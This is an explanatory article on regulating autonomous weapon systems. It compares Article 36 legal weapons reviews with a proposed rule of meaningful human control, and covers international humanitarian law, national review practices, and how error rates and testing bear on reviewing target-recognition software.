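# Legal weapons reviews and meaningful human control as two ways to regulate autonomous weapons

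## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the two proposals

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further action by a human operator. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and two ideas for restraining them have dominated the debate. One relies on most states' existing duty to check whether their new weapons are legal. The other is a new international rule requiring people to keep meaningful control over the use of force. Both build on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflicts are fought.

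### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a target profile, which is the sensor data set to count as a target, and strikes if they match. The person who activates the weapon therefore decides roughly where and for how long it will operate, but not which particular object it hits or when, and most of the legal argument arises from this limit on the person's control.

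A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot, who may be on another continent, picks the target and fires. The drone can fly itself to the area, or keep its aim on a vehicle the pilot has already chosen, and still fall outside the ICRC's definition, which counts only autonomy in selecting and striking targets. Software that just suggests targets also falls outside it. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. An operator who approves such suggestions without checking them is a serious worry, but this does not make the weapon autonomous.

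Whether a weapon is autonomous sometimes depends on how it is used. A loitering munition, for example, is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. UNODA explains that either an operator on the ground or the sensors on board may locate the target. The munition is an autonomous weapon when its sensors choose the target, but is close to a slow guided missile when an operator does.

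The broad definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine has a sensor, a very crude target profile (whatever presses on it) and no human in between, so the ICRC treats it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. Some people find this absurd and would reserve the term for more sophisticated weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the broad definition the "standard view" and note that the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all share it. They contrast it with more demanding definitions, such as that in a 2017 British doctrine, which reserved autonomy for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". That wording allowed the British government to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. The broad definition has the opposite fault, because it includes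 missile interceptors and other equipment that has been in service for decades. Lundgren and Wood make the same complaint about the wording that UN experts produced in 2026. The broad definition is still the better starting point for a discussion of law, since a definition that hardly any weapon meets would leave little to regulate.

The ICRC reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present and nearly always with a human supervisor who can step in. It also says these limits are loosening as armed forces add AI to targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets. In June 2026, its advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* called the weapons "already a reality".

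### The rules on attacks

The most important treaty here is Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. It had 175 parties by June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The ICRC regards the main rules on attacks as also being customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. But Article 36, the provision on checking new weapons, binds only the parties.

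The wording of the three main rules below follows the official text in the ICRC's edition of the *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010).

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The second half of that test is harder for a machine to apply. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target on the way there, but not after the army has returned it to its owner, even though its shape and heat signature are the same. A tank is much easier to classify because it is military by nature.

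Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander may bomb a military radar in an empty field, but may have to spare an identical radar next to an occupied block of flats. The treaty contains no formula for comparing harm with advantage. The commander has to weigh what is foreseeable before the attack, so the actual outcome does not determine whether the attack was proportionate.

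Precautions are the practical steps that limit civilian harm. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Suppose a crew is guiding a missile towards a bridge and a crowded bus drives onto the bridge. The crew must divert the missile if it still can and the likely deaths are now out of proportion to the military value of destroying the bridge.

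In all three examples somebody looks at a situation and judges it. With an autonomous weapon, that judgement comes earlier, because nobody looks again between activation and strike unless a supervisor is watching. The ICRC concludes that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This assessment is manageable for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea. In a city it seems nearly impossible, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on where and for how long such weapons run. Not all states accept this reading, and they disagree even about whether an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, or only when the weapon fixes on a target.

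### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

A weapon can be unlawful in itself, or it can be a lawful weapon that somebody uses unlawfully. A rifle is lawful, and shooting a civilian with it is a crime that says nothing against rifles. A biological weapon is unlawful whoever holds it and wherever they point it. The general test, for weapons that no treaty bans by name, is partly whether a user can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. If the answer is no in the normal or expected circumstances of use, lawyers call the weapon indiscriminate by nature. (A separate rule bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.)

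An autonomous weapon can be unlawful in itself or only in how it is used. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, although the same weapon might be lawful in a desert battle between armoured columns. The ICRC thinks that a machine-learning weapon whose functioning can change after activation, in ways its user cannot foresee, would probably be unlawful in itself, because using it amounts to attacking without knowing what it will hit. A commander has to judge the first problem at the time of the attack, while a lawyer could in principle catch the second before the weapon leaves the factory. Most real systems will probably be of the first kind, lawful in some places and unlawful in others, so reviewing the weapon alone will do little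 to settle whether using it is lawful.

The Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions and is named after the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens, is a fallback for cases that the specific rules do not cover. In the version in Additional Protocol I, people whom no treaty provision covers remain protected by principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Conduct is therefore not permitted merely because no treaty prohibits it. Critics of autonomous weapons rely on the clause because no treaty mentions these weapons as such. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* reports on a meeting about whether humanity and public conscience could allow a machine to hold powers of life and death, and records that humanitarian agencies objected to the loss of human agency and dignity and to the erosion of moral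 responsibility. However, the clause is a weak basis for a ban because it names no weapon and provides no way to establish what public conscience demands. It has therefore been used mainly to argue for a new rule.

### The forum and its consensus rule

States have argued about a new rule on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the convention itself holds only general provisions, while five annexed protocols contain the bans and limits on weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons. Any party can propose another protocol. In 1995 the parties adopted one against blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, and supporters of a rule on autonomous weapons often cite it as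 proof that early action can work. The convention has 128 parties, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, drafts the texts on autonomous weapons.

The CCW decides by consensus, which is a lower bar than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two UN disarmament officials, define consensus in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* as the absence of any formal objection, so a state can dislike much of a text, record its reservations and still let it pass. There is a decent case for this rule, because disarmament affects national security and many governments believe that decisions will be credible and carried out only if every state can accept them. A ban on autonomous weapons would certainly be worth less without the states that build them.

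In practice, though, a single state can block a decision, and Ebo and Prizeman record the growing complaint that consensus has become a de facto veto. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, described a meeting at which Russia alone overrode the priorities of nearly everyone else. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others also kept the parties from opening treaty negotiations at the Review Conference of November 2026. The consensus rule also shapes the texts that do pass, since the majority cuts them until no state objects. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" partly determined the outcome of the conference's closing night, and the final text uses "elaborate"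 instead.

States can also negotiate outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly votes when its members cannot agree, and in 1997 a large majority of states, unsatisfied with the CCW's restrictions on landmines, banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. The drawback is that states that object to such a treaty can decline to join it.

### The two proposals

The first proposal is to rely on weapons reviews. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state conducts the review itself and applies existing law, including the three rules above. Those who would rely on reviews alone think that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and needs only to be applied properly. Russia argued at the 2026 conference that current IHL governs these technologies, Jurist reports, while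 the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. The ICRC, which campaigns for a treaty, also supports reviews. It calls them "a critical tool" and believes that a rigorous review should already stop the worst systems.

The second proposal is an international rule requiring human control, under which people must understand a weapon and its use well enough, and have enough power over it, to answer for each attack. In the ICRC's version, states would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, they would agree limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and require effective supervision with a way to intervene. The ICRC wants this in a treaty mainly because states interpret the existing rules differently. Two governments can review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite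 conclusions, and a common rule would make that less likely.

"Article 36" can refer to either the treaty provision on weapons reviews or a British non-profit named after it. The non-profit coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and campaigns for that proposal. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the non-profit urged states to move directly to negotiations, or to begin them independently of the CCW.

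The two proposals also apply at different times. A review takes place mainly before fielding and assesses a type of weapon in its expected uses, with a new review if a later modification changes how the weapon works. A requirement of human control applies up to and during each attack. For a loitering munition that seeks out air-defence radars, the reviewing lawyer asks, perhaps years before any war, whether its target profile can distinguish military radars from civilian ones and whether the munition can be aimed and limited as the law requires. The commander who launches it has to know whether there is a civilian airport inside the search area for that attack, and whether anyone can recall the munition if a refugee convoy stops beside the radar. No lawyer could have answered those questions in advance. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* states the principle that human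 input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control in use.

The separation is incomplete, because control in use depends on design. The commander can recall the munition only if the engineers built in a way to do so, and the review is an obvious time to check whether they did.

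## What Article 36 requires and how a weapons review is done

Article 36 is a single sentence requiring a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The drafters left the key terms undefined, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, traces considerable disagreement among states and scholars to that omission. The drafters also did not prescribe a procedure, and the closest substitute is the ICRC's non-binding *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). The ICRC reported in 2016 that it was updating the guide, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* still described the new version as forthcoming in 2019. No later edition seems to have appeared, so lawyers continue to work from the 2006 text.

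### The wording

The words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" cover every stage from the first research to the day a weapon enters service. Buchan thinks the duty already applies when a government pays a company or university to research a weapon, although a review at that point can be light. It also applies to weapons that a state develops only for export. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's, partly because it may plan to use the weapon differently. Article 36 binds states, which leaves a gap when a private company develops a weapon with its own money. On Buchan's reading, the duty then begins only when a state examines the weapon for some legal purpose, such as deciding on an export licence. The main practical reason to start a review early is to avoid wasting money, since procurement can take years and a government that consults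 its lawyers at the end may find that it has paid for something it cannot use.

"New" means new to the state, so a forty-year-old howitzer needs a review if the army buying it has never owned one. The ICRC would also have states review an approved weapon again if a modification changes how it functions, or if the state joins a treaty that affects it. It is hard to decide how large a modification must be to need a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. By that test, a drone made lighter to save fuel needs no new review, but software for defending a state's own networks needs one if programmers alter it to pursue attackers into theirs. The test in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) is stricter, at least on paper, because any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. The choice between the two tests matters most for software,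 because its makers keep updating it.

A "weapon" is an instrument for carrying out attacks, together with anything integral to it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, count a targeting sensor as part of its missile system. "Means" also covers equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. British lawyers review laser designators, data links and the software that processes target data, but a new tactical radio may not count. Buchan argues that Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza to mark suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, is a means of warfare even though people make the final decision. The category can therefore include software that is not an autonomous weapon.

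A "method" is a standing way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones. Formal reviews of methods are rare. For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) collected questionnaire answers from nine governments for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Dutch reviewers reported that they had done only one review of a method. Commanders' decisions about tactics in a particular operation usually go to the legal advisers whom Article 82 of the Protocol requires armed forces to have available. Some governments also leave nuclear weapons out of their reviews. The United Kingdom made a reservation to that effect when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, and Germany holds that the rules the Protocol introduced apply only to conventional weapons.

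The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol confines the question to a weapon's "normal or expected use". Read literally, "in some or all circumstances" would cover every weapon, since using any weapon is a crime in some circumstance. The limit is sensible, but it makes the review depend heavily on what the armed forces say they intend to do. A mortar is easier to approve for open country than for cities, and the service that wants the mortar usually supplies the statement of its intended use. The ICRC tries to counter this by having reviewers examine doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement along with the design. Even so, a system can pass review and cause problems later. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* includes the argument that Lavender could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of a review, and that the difficulty lies more in how staff use it and in the large volume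 of targeting data it generates.

Finally, reviewers have to apply "any other rule of international law applicable" to their own state. That includes IHL, human rights law and arms control treaties, so the same weapon can properly pass in one country and fail in another. New Zealand's reviewers apply the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, while US policy in 2017 still treated them as legitimate. Within one country, a weapon can also be lawful for some users but not others. Customary law forbids using riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, but police forces use them routinely. British and Norwegian reviewers go beyond the article by considering rules they expect to take effect soon, which again saves money. The article does not require an ethical assessment, although Norwegian reviewers consider ethical concerns and Dutch reviewers consider publicity.

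### The order of a review

Reviewers who follow the ICRC guide begin with bans on particular weapons, because a weapon under an absolute ban needs no further analysis. They check the treaties their state has joined, including those on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. Then they check the bans in customary law, such as those on poison and bullets that expand in the body.

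Most weapons pass this step, and the reviewers turn to the general rules. One of these protects enemy soldiers by forbidding weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Reviewers compare the injuries a weapon causes with its military purpose. The ICRC wants them to know how large the wounds are, how many of the wounded are likely to die in the field and later in hospital, whether the design causes a specific disability or disfigurement, and whether a reasonably equipped medical facility could treat the victims. Suffering with no military purpose clearly breaks the rule. States differ on how to apply it in other cases, and some also ask whether a less harmful weapon would do the same job.

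The rule against indiscriminate weapons depends more on engineering data. Reviewers need figures on a weapon's accuracy, its failure rate, the area it covers and how long it stays dangerous after it has served its purpose. They also consider proportionality, but only in a limited way, because the answer changes with each attack. They can establish in advance whether a commander could use the weapon lawfully in reasonably foreseeable situations. For example, a bomb with a very wide destructive radius may be hard to use lawfully against a target among civilians. The ICRC would approve such a weapon only with conditions.

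The environmental rule covers methods and means of warfare that are likely or intended to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". This is a high threshold because the damage must meet all three conditions. Reviewers look for adequate scientific studies, an estimate of how long the damage would last, and evidence on whether anyone could reverse it.

The Martens clause comes last, and states disagree about whether it belongs in a review. If no existing rule covers a weapon, the ICRC would still treat it as unlawful if it inherently contravenes the clause. On that view, a reviewer could reject an autonomous weapon that targets people even if it broke no other rule. Buchan finds too little state practice to support this view and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit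 any particular weapon. In the SIPRI survey, Belgium keeps the clause in mind without considering it separately, and New Zealand does not specifically consider it. A reviewer who rejected a weapon on this ground alone would probably struggle to persuade a ministry that wanted it.

### Evidence and decisions

Lawyers cannot answer most of these questions alone. Belgium's commission has a military doctor among its six permanent members, and the ICRC recommends bringing in weapons engineers and environmental experts too. A harder problem is that much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer or the service that wants the weapon. The ICRC would therefore give reviewers the power to order their own tests.

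The states that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed vary in how thoroughly they check the information they receive. Sweden's reviewers rely on documents from the agency that requested the review, although they can ask for more. The Dutch never accept a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is legal. In Belgium, specialists at the Royal Military Academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impact, and the commission used the results to recommend safety distances for users. Dutch reviewers usually leave a weapon's reliability to the people who run the purchase. That is reasonable for an artillery shell, but less so for a weapon that uses sensors to select its target, because an unreliable one may hit the wrong target.

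A reviewer may approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. According to the ICRC, reviewers can also withhold approval until the engineers change the design. Conditions are common, and the Dutch reported that they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without any. The armed forces then write the conditions into operating instructions or rules of engagement. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could approve for use against buildings and vehicles with nobody in or near them, but not against people. Another example is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle works properly. Such conditions are useful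 only if the commander knows about them and can tell when they no longer hold.

Outright rejection is probably rarer. Germany told SIPRI that legal grounds alone decide only a small number of cases, such as those under an absolute ban. In the Netherlands, reviewers warn the requesting service early if the answer will be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. A count of formal rejections would therefore understate how many weapons the process stops, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

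The legal force of the decision also varies. The ICRC argues that a state must halt the development or purchase of a weapon once its reviewers find that the law prohibits it. New Zealand comes close to this model, since its forces may not acquire a weapon that fails the review, and nobody can appeal. In Norway the findings are advisory. They carry significant weight, but the defence minister can in principle set them aside.

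### Sweden, the United Kingdom and Australia

Sweden set up its review delegation in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. The government appoints the delegation's members, who include lawyers, doctors, military experts and weapons engineers, but the delegation is not part of the government. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the armed forces and other agencies have to report all weapons projects to it, and its remit includes purchases by the police and the coast guard. It carries out only two or three reviews a year. If a weapon falls short, the delegation urges the agency to change the design or limit its use, but it cannot forbid the purchase, and the agency can appeal to the government. Anyone may ask to see the delegation's unclassified documents.

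Military lawyers from the navy, army and air force carry out British weapons reviews. They work in a Ministry of Defence think tank that is independent of the three services' chains of command. They review a project when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, again when it commits to buying a particular product, and again when the finished equipment enters service. One lawyer follows the project throughout and asks the procurement team to confirm the technical facts in the draft review, which a second lawyer must approve. When troops need something urgently, the lawyers can give an oral opinion first and write the full one later. They also record each decision that an item needs no review, which makes it harder to overlook a borderline case.

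In Australia, under a 2005 instruction that the ICRC describes, the head of the defence force's legal service reviews each weapon with technical help from other defence agencies and keeps a register of every review. Modifications made in the field also need vetting. A later internal document from the Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point and bars any new or materially modified weapon from entering service without a review. The defence force has since revised its guide to reviews, and the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* describes a new part for the legal officers who carry them out. For autonomous weapons, the 2024 version continues the review after the weapon enters service, which goes further than Buchan thinks Article 36 requires.

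The Swedish reviewers have the least contact with the people who buy the weapons, which makes it easier to say no. The British reviewers have the most, so they hear of problems while they are still cheap to fix, but they also spend years working alongside a team that wants the project to succeed. So few of the decisions are public that it is hard to know which arrangement produces better ones.

### Which states have to do reviews

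Article 36 does not bind the military powers outside the Protocol, but two of them, the United States and Israel, review their weapons as a matter of policy. Buchan knows of no other state outside the Protocol that does.

Lawyers dispute whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to do reviews, and the evidence that it does is weak. A practice becomes customary law when states follow it widely because they believe the law requires it. The main argument for a customary duty is that very many states have joined the Protocol. Buchan also counts an 1868 declaration on explosive bullets as an earlier version of the duty. This seems generous, since the states that signed it only reserved the right to reach an understanding about future inventions. But most parties to the Protocol appear not to do reviews, and the practice of states outside it carries special weight. The United States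 has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them an obligation.

A better argument starts from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which also binds the United States and Israel and commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue that a state that fields a military AI system without assessing whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. The ICRC and Buchan also derive a duty to review from this article. Buchan considers it narrower than Article 36, because it requires a review only before fielding and only against IHL. Goussac and Liivoja point out that it is also wider in some ways, since it covers more than "new"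 weapons and continues after a weapon enters use. That would suit systems whose behaviour changes after fielding. These arguments have not persuaded the US government, which concedes no legal obligation and could in principle change its policy.

### How many states do them

Fewer than 20 states have a formal review mechanism, according to the best available figure. SIPRI gave that figure in 2015, and Buchan repeated it in 2026, citing the 2019 article in The Strategist. Nobody seems to have published a newer systematic count. Even if there were 20 such states and all were among the Protocol's 175 parties, they would be about one party in nine.

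The figure covers only states known to have a mechanism, so it depends on what governments disclose. For its 2006 guide, the ICRC obtained the founding documents of six national mechanisms. France and the United Kingdom told it that they also did reviews but did not share their instructions. SIPRI's questionnaire produced nine national descriptions in 2017. Other states may do reviews without publicising them. Fourteen states took part in a forum on weapons reviews that the UK Ministry of Defence organised in 2015, although attendance does not prove that a state has a review procedure.

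The count also depends on what legally qualifies as a review mechanism. The ICRC reads Article 36 as requiring a standing mechanism, but Buchan thinks a temporary committee or a single qualified official is enough. If Buchan is right, a state without a permanent body might still be complying. This could explain some of the gap, particularly for small countries that seldom buy weapons. It can hardly explain all of it, because well over a hundred parties have no known mechanism and most of them presumably buy weapons sometimes.

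### Each state as its own judge

The main practical advantage of reviews is that they already exist. A state can start reviewing weapons without waiting for an international agreement, and states that opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons also do reviews. Reviews involve lawyers while engineers can still change the design. They can also stop a purchase, at least where the decision binds the ministry or where, as in the Netherlands, an armed service would rather withdraw a request than have it refused.

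The most serious objection is that a state judges its own weapons. Even in Sweden, where the reviewers are independent, an agency can appeal their decision to the government, which may want the weapon as much as the agency does. SIPRI (2015) described Article 36 reviews as "beyond any kind of international oversight" and found no established standards for them. The Protocol does not require states to report regularly on how they apply it, and no international body checks whether they do reviews. Few review mechanisms are known, which suggests that most parties neglect the duty without consequence.

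Secrecy makes this worse. Governments usually keep the reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether an assessment was rigorous or a formality. Buchan notes that this makes people doubt whether states do the reviews properly, or at all. The reviews may even have become less open. The ICRC wrote in 2006 that most American review reports were unclassified and available to the public on request, but Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the records were classified.

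Governments are partly justified in keeping their reviews secret, because a thorough review of a missile contains its accuracy, its failure rate and the conditions in which it performs badly, all of which would be useful to an enemy. Goussac and Liivoja accept that states may protect both the technical detail and the outcome of a review, but argue that they can still disclose how they carry out reviews, at which stages and against which standards. The Protocol arguably requires some of this already. Under Article 84, parties must send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the treaty, and the ICRC takes this to include their review procedures.

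Some states share their methods voluntarily. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). These exchanges help governments that want to start doing reviews but do not know how. They are less useful for reassuring rivals, because a state can describe an excellent procedure and then apply it carelessly to the weapon it wants most, and other states would have no way to find out. Goussac and Liivoja observe that nuclear and chemical weapons have international verification regimes, while military AI has none.

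## Reviewing a weapon that selects its own targets

A lawyer who reviews a rifle can concentrate on its accuracy and the wounds it causes, because a soldier picks the target and the lawfulness of an attack depends mainly on the soldier. Engineers build part of the targeting into an autonomous weapon, so the reviewer has to predict how well it will distinguish military objects from civilian ones in places that nobody has yet chosen.

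In *New Capabilities in Warfare* (2012), Backstrom, an engineer, and Henderson, an Australian air force lawyer, point out that a lawyer could review a sword just by looking at it, but has to understand the design, manufacture and testing of a guided weapon that can fire on its own. One of their examples is an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under a load of 150 kilograms. A nine-year-old girl who weighs 40 kilograms exerts a force of 167 kilograms when she runs downhill barefoot, so the mine could kill her even if it worked exactly as specified.

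More sophisticated weapons have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, a speaker explains that every such weapon contains a model of the environment in which it can operate. The weapon becomes unpredictable outside that environment, or if the environment changes unexpectedly. Martin Hagström, who managed weapons research for the Swedish armed forces, called the conditions a system can handle its "design space". According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Hagström thought autonomous weapons could not be perfectly predictable, but considered extensive testing an important part of any review.

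### The same error rate in different places

Suppose that a munition recognises military vehicles by their shape and heat. It detects 99% of the military vehicles in its search area and misclassifies 1% of the civilian ones as military. Suppose also that an army launches as many of these munitions as it needs, and that they hit every vehicle they classify as military. The outcome among 10,000 vehicles then depends on how many are military.

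| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |

A munition that correctly classifies 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian ones can still hit as many civilian vehicles as military ones. On a highway with 100 military vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones, it would strike 99 of each if it attacked every vehicle it identified as military. Near a front line where half the vehicles are military, only 1% of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles. If a fraction m of the vehicles is military, and the munition detects a fraction d of those and misidentifies a fraction f of the civilian ones, the civilian share of strikes is f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + dm]. To reduce that share to 1% on the highway, engineers would have to cut the misidentification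 rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

A reviewer could reasonably approve this munition for the front and refuse it for the highway. But that approval would assume that civilian traffic at the front stays light. If a nearby town starts to evacuate, cars fill the road at the front and the figures move towards those for the highway, even though the weapon has not changed. Real error rates also differ between places, since a highway may carry buses, fire engines and old army lorries that were not in the training data.

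A single accuracy figure is easy to misread. Backstrom and Henderson equate 95% reliability, which might be acceptable for whether a munition explodes, with an autonomous weapon that fires at the wrong target one time in twenty. That is correct if 95% of the weapon's strikes hit lawful targets. If the figure instead means that the software correctly classifies 95% of each kind of vehicle, the munitions on the highway would strike 95 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones. A reviewer has to find out which rate the manufacturer measured.

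The law sets no numerical threshold for the result. Backstrom and Henderson note that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a standard of "reasonable belief" that an object is a lawful target, while at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. A programmer has to turn such a phrase into a number, for example a 95% match with the target profile, and then allow for sensor error. If the sensors may be off by one percentage point, the measured match has to be at least 96%. If they may be off by ten points, even a measured match of 100% is too low, and the weapon should never fire.

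Requiring a closer match spares more civilian vehicles but also lets more military ones escape. The lawyer and the armed service may want different settings, because missing a tank breaks no rule of IHL but can get soldiers killed. Shortening the list of targets is a partial solution. Backstrom and Henderson suggest programming a weapon to look only for valuable objects that are military by nature, such as mobile air-defence launchers, and to ignore lawful targets that are harder to classify. The army would lose some capability, but the programmers would no longer have to work out when a civilian truck has become a military objective.

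Accurate target recognition would still not protect bystanders. In 2012 Backstrom and Henderson knew of no weapon with sensors or software for detecting civilians near a target. A munition without them could correctly distinguish a military lorry from the bus beside it and still destroy both. The figures in the table cover only misidentified vehicles, so the reviewer would need a separate estimate of the harm each correct strike causes nearby.

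### How much testing is enough

Suppose the reviewer wants evidence that the munition misidentifies fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. Engineers present it with civilian vehicles one at a time and count the mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a munition with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 should have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 with p = 0.001 gives about 3,000 trials.

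The calculation assumes that the munition makes no mistakes. If it makes one, the engineers need about 4,700 trials to support the same conclusion. The number of trials is also inversely proportional to the permitted error rate, so the rate of 1 in 10,000 needed for the highway would take about 30,000 trials without an error. That many trials may be feasible with recorded images, but hardly with live flights.

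The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand pictures of the same ten buses are much weaker evidence than pictures of 3,000 different vehicles, because software that recognises a bus in one picture will probably recognise it in the next. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. A reviewer who wanted the same assurance separately for four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night would need 24 sets of trials, or about 72,000 trials. These would still not cover a type of civilian vehicle that the engineers had left out.

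Backstrom and Henderson warn that running fewer tests to save money may only mislead, because the results cannot give the confidence that the decision requires. They would have the state restrict the weapon's approved uses until experience in the field provides the missing evidence. The state could also begin with a trial period in which a human operator approves every strike, and analyse the data after each mission. This is a sensible way to collect evidence under real conditions, provided that the operator checks each target independently. However, it is slow and provides evidence only from places where the army has fought.

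Backstrom and Henderson also want lawyers to help design the tests. Lawyers could turn a worry too vague to measure, such as that the weapon might attack ambulances, into a limit engineers can test, such as how often the software may misidentify marked ambulances at night and in dust. A lawyer without clearance to see the whole design could still specify what the tests must establish. A state that buys the weapon abroad has less influence, and Backstrom and Henderson observe that a manufacturer may refuse to disclose enough about its encrypted software for the buyer to judge the algorithms.

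Even full access to the software might not be enough for a review, because developers often cannot explain why a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) classified an object as it did. Buchan argues that without a sound technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". This seems too harsh when the trials are numerous, independent and realistic, since 3,000 correct answers in a row are unlikely to be luck. But an explanation is very useful for predicting how the network will perform in untested conditions. If it identifies vehicles by their background, for instance, its accuracy may collapse when the season changes.

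An enemy makes prediction even harder, because it can look for the rare case in which the software fails and then reproduce it. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport. Random trials don't reliably predict how often such failures will happen. Buchan would require the technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit the system to defensive use, stable environments or operation under direct human control, and refuse approval if those limits are impossible or inadequate.

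Defensive systems show why such limits can work. The ICRC's 2016 report describes an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases. Its operators activate it for limited periods, its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian aircraft, and lawyers review it periodically. A speaker at the meeting said there had been no reports of civilian harm from the system in 11 years. The record is encouraging, but a base under rocket fire is a much simpler setting than a highway.

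### When an update makes a weapon new

Any test result applies to a particular version of the software. At an American symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them as targets. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army officers McKee and Colclough use this scenario to ask when a software update needs a new legal review. The enemy may change tactics again within days, and the update may have to reach troops within hours.

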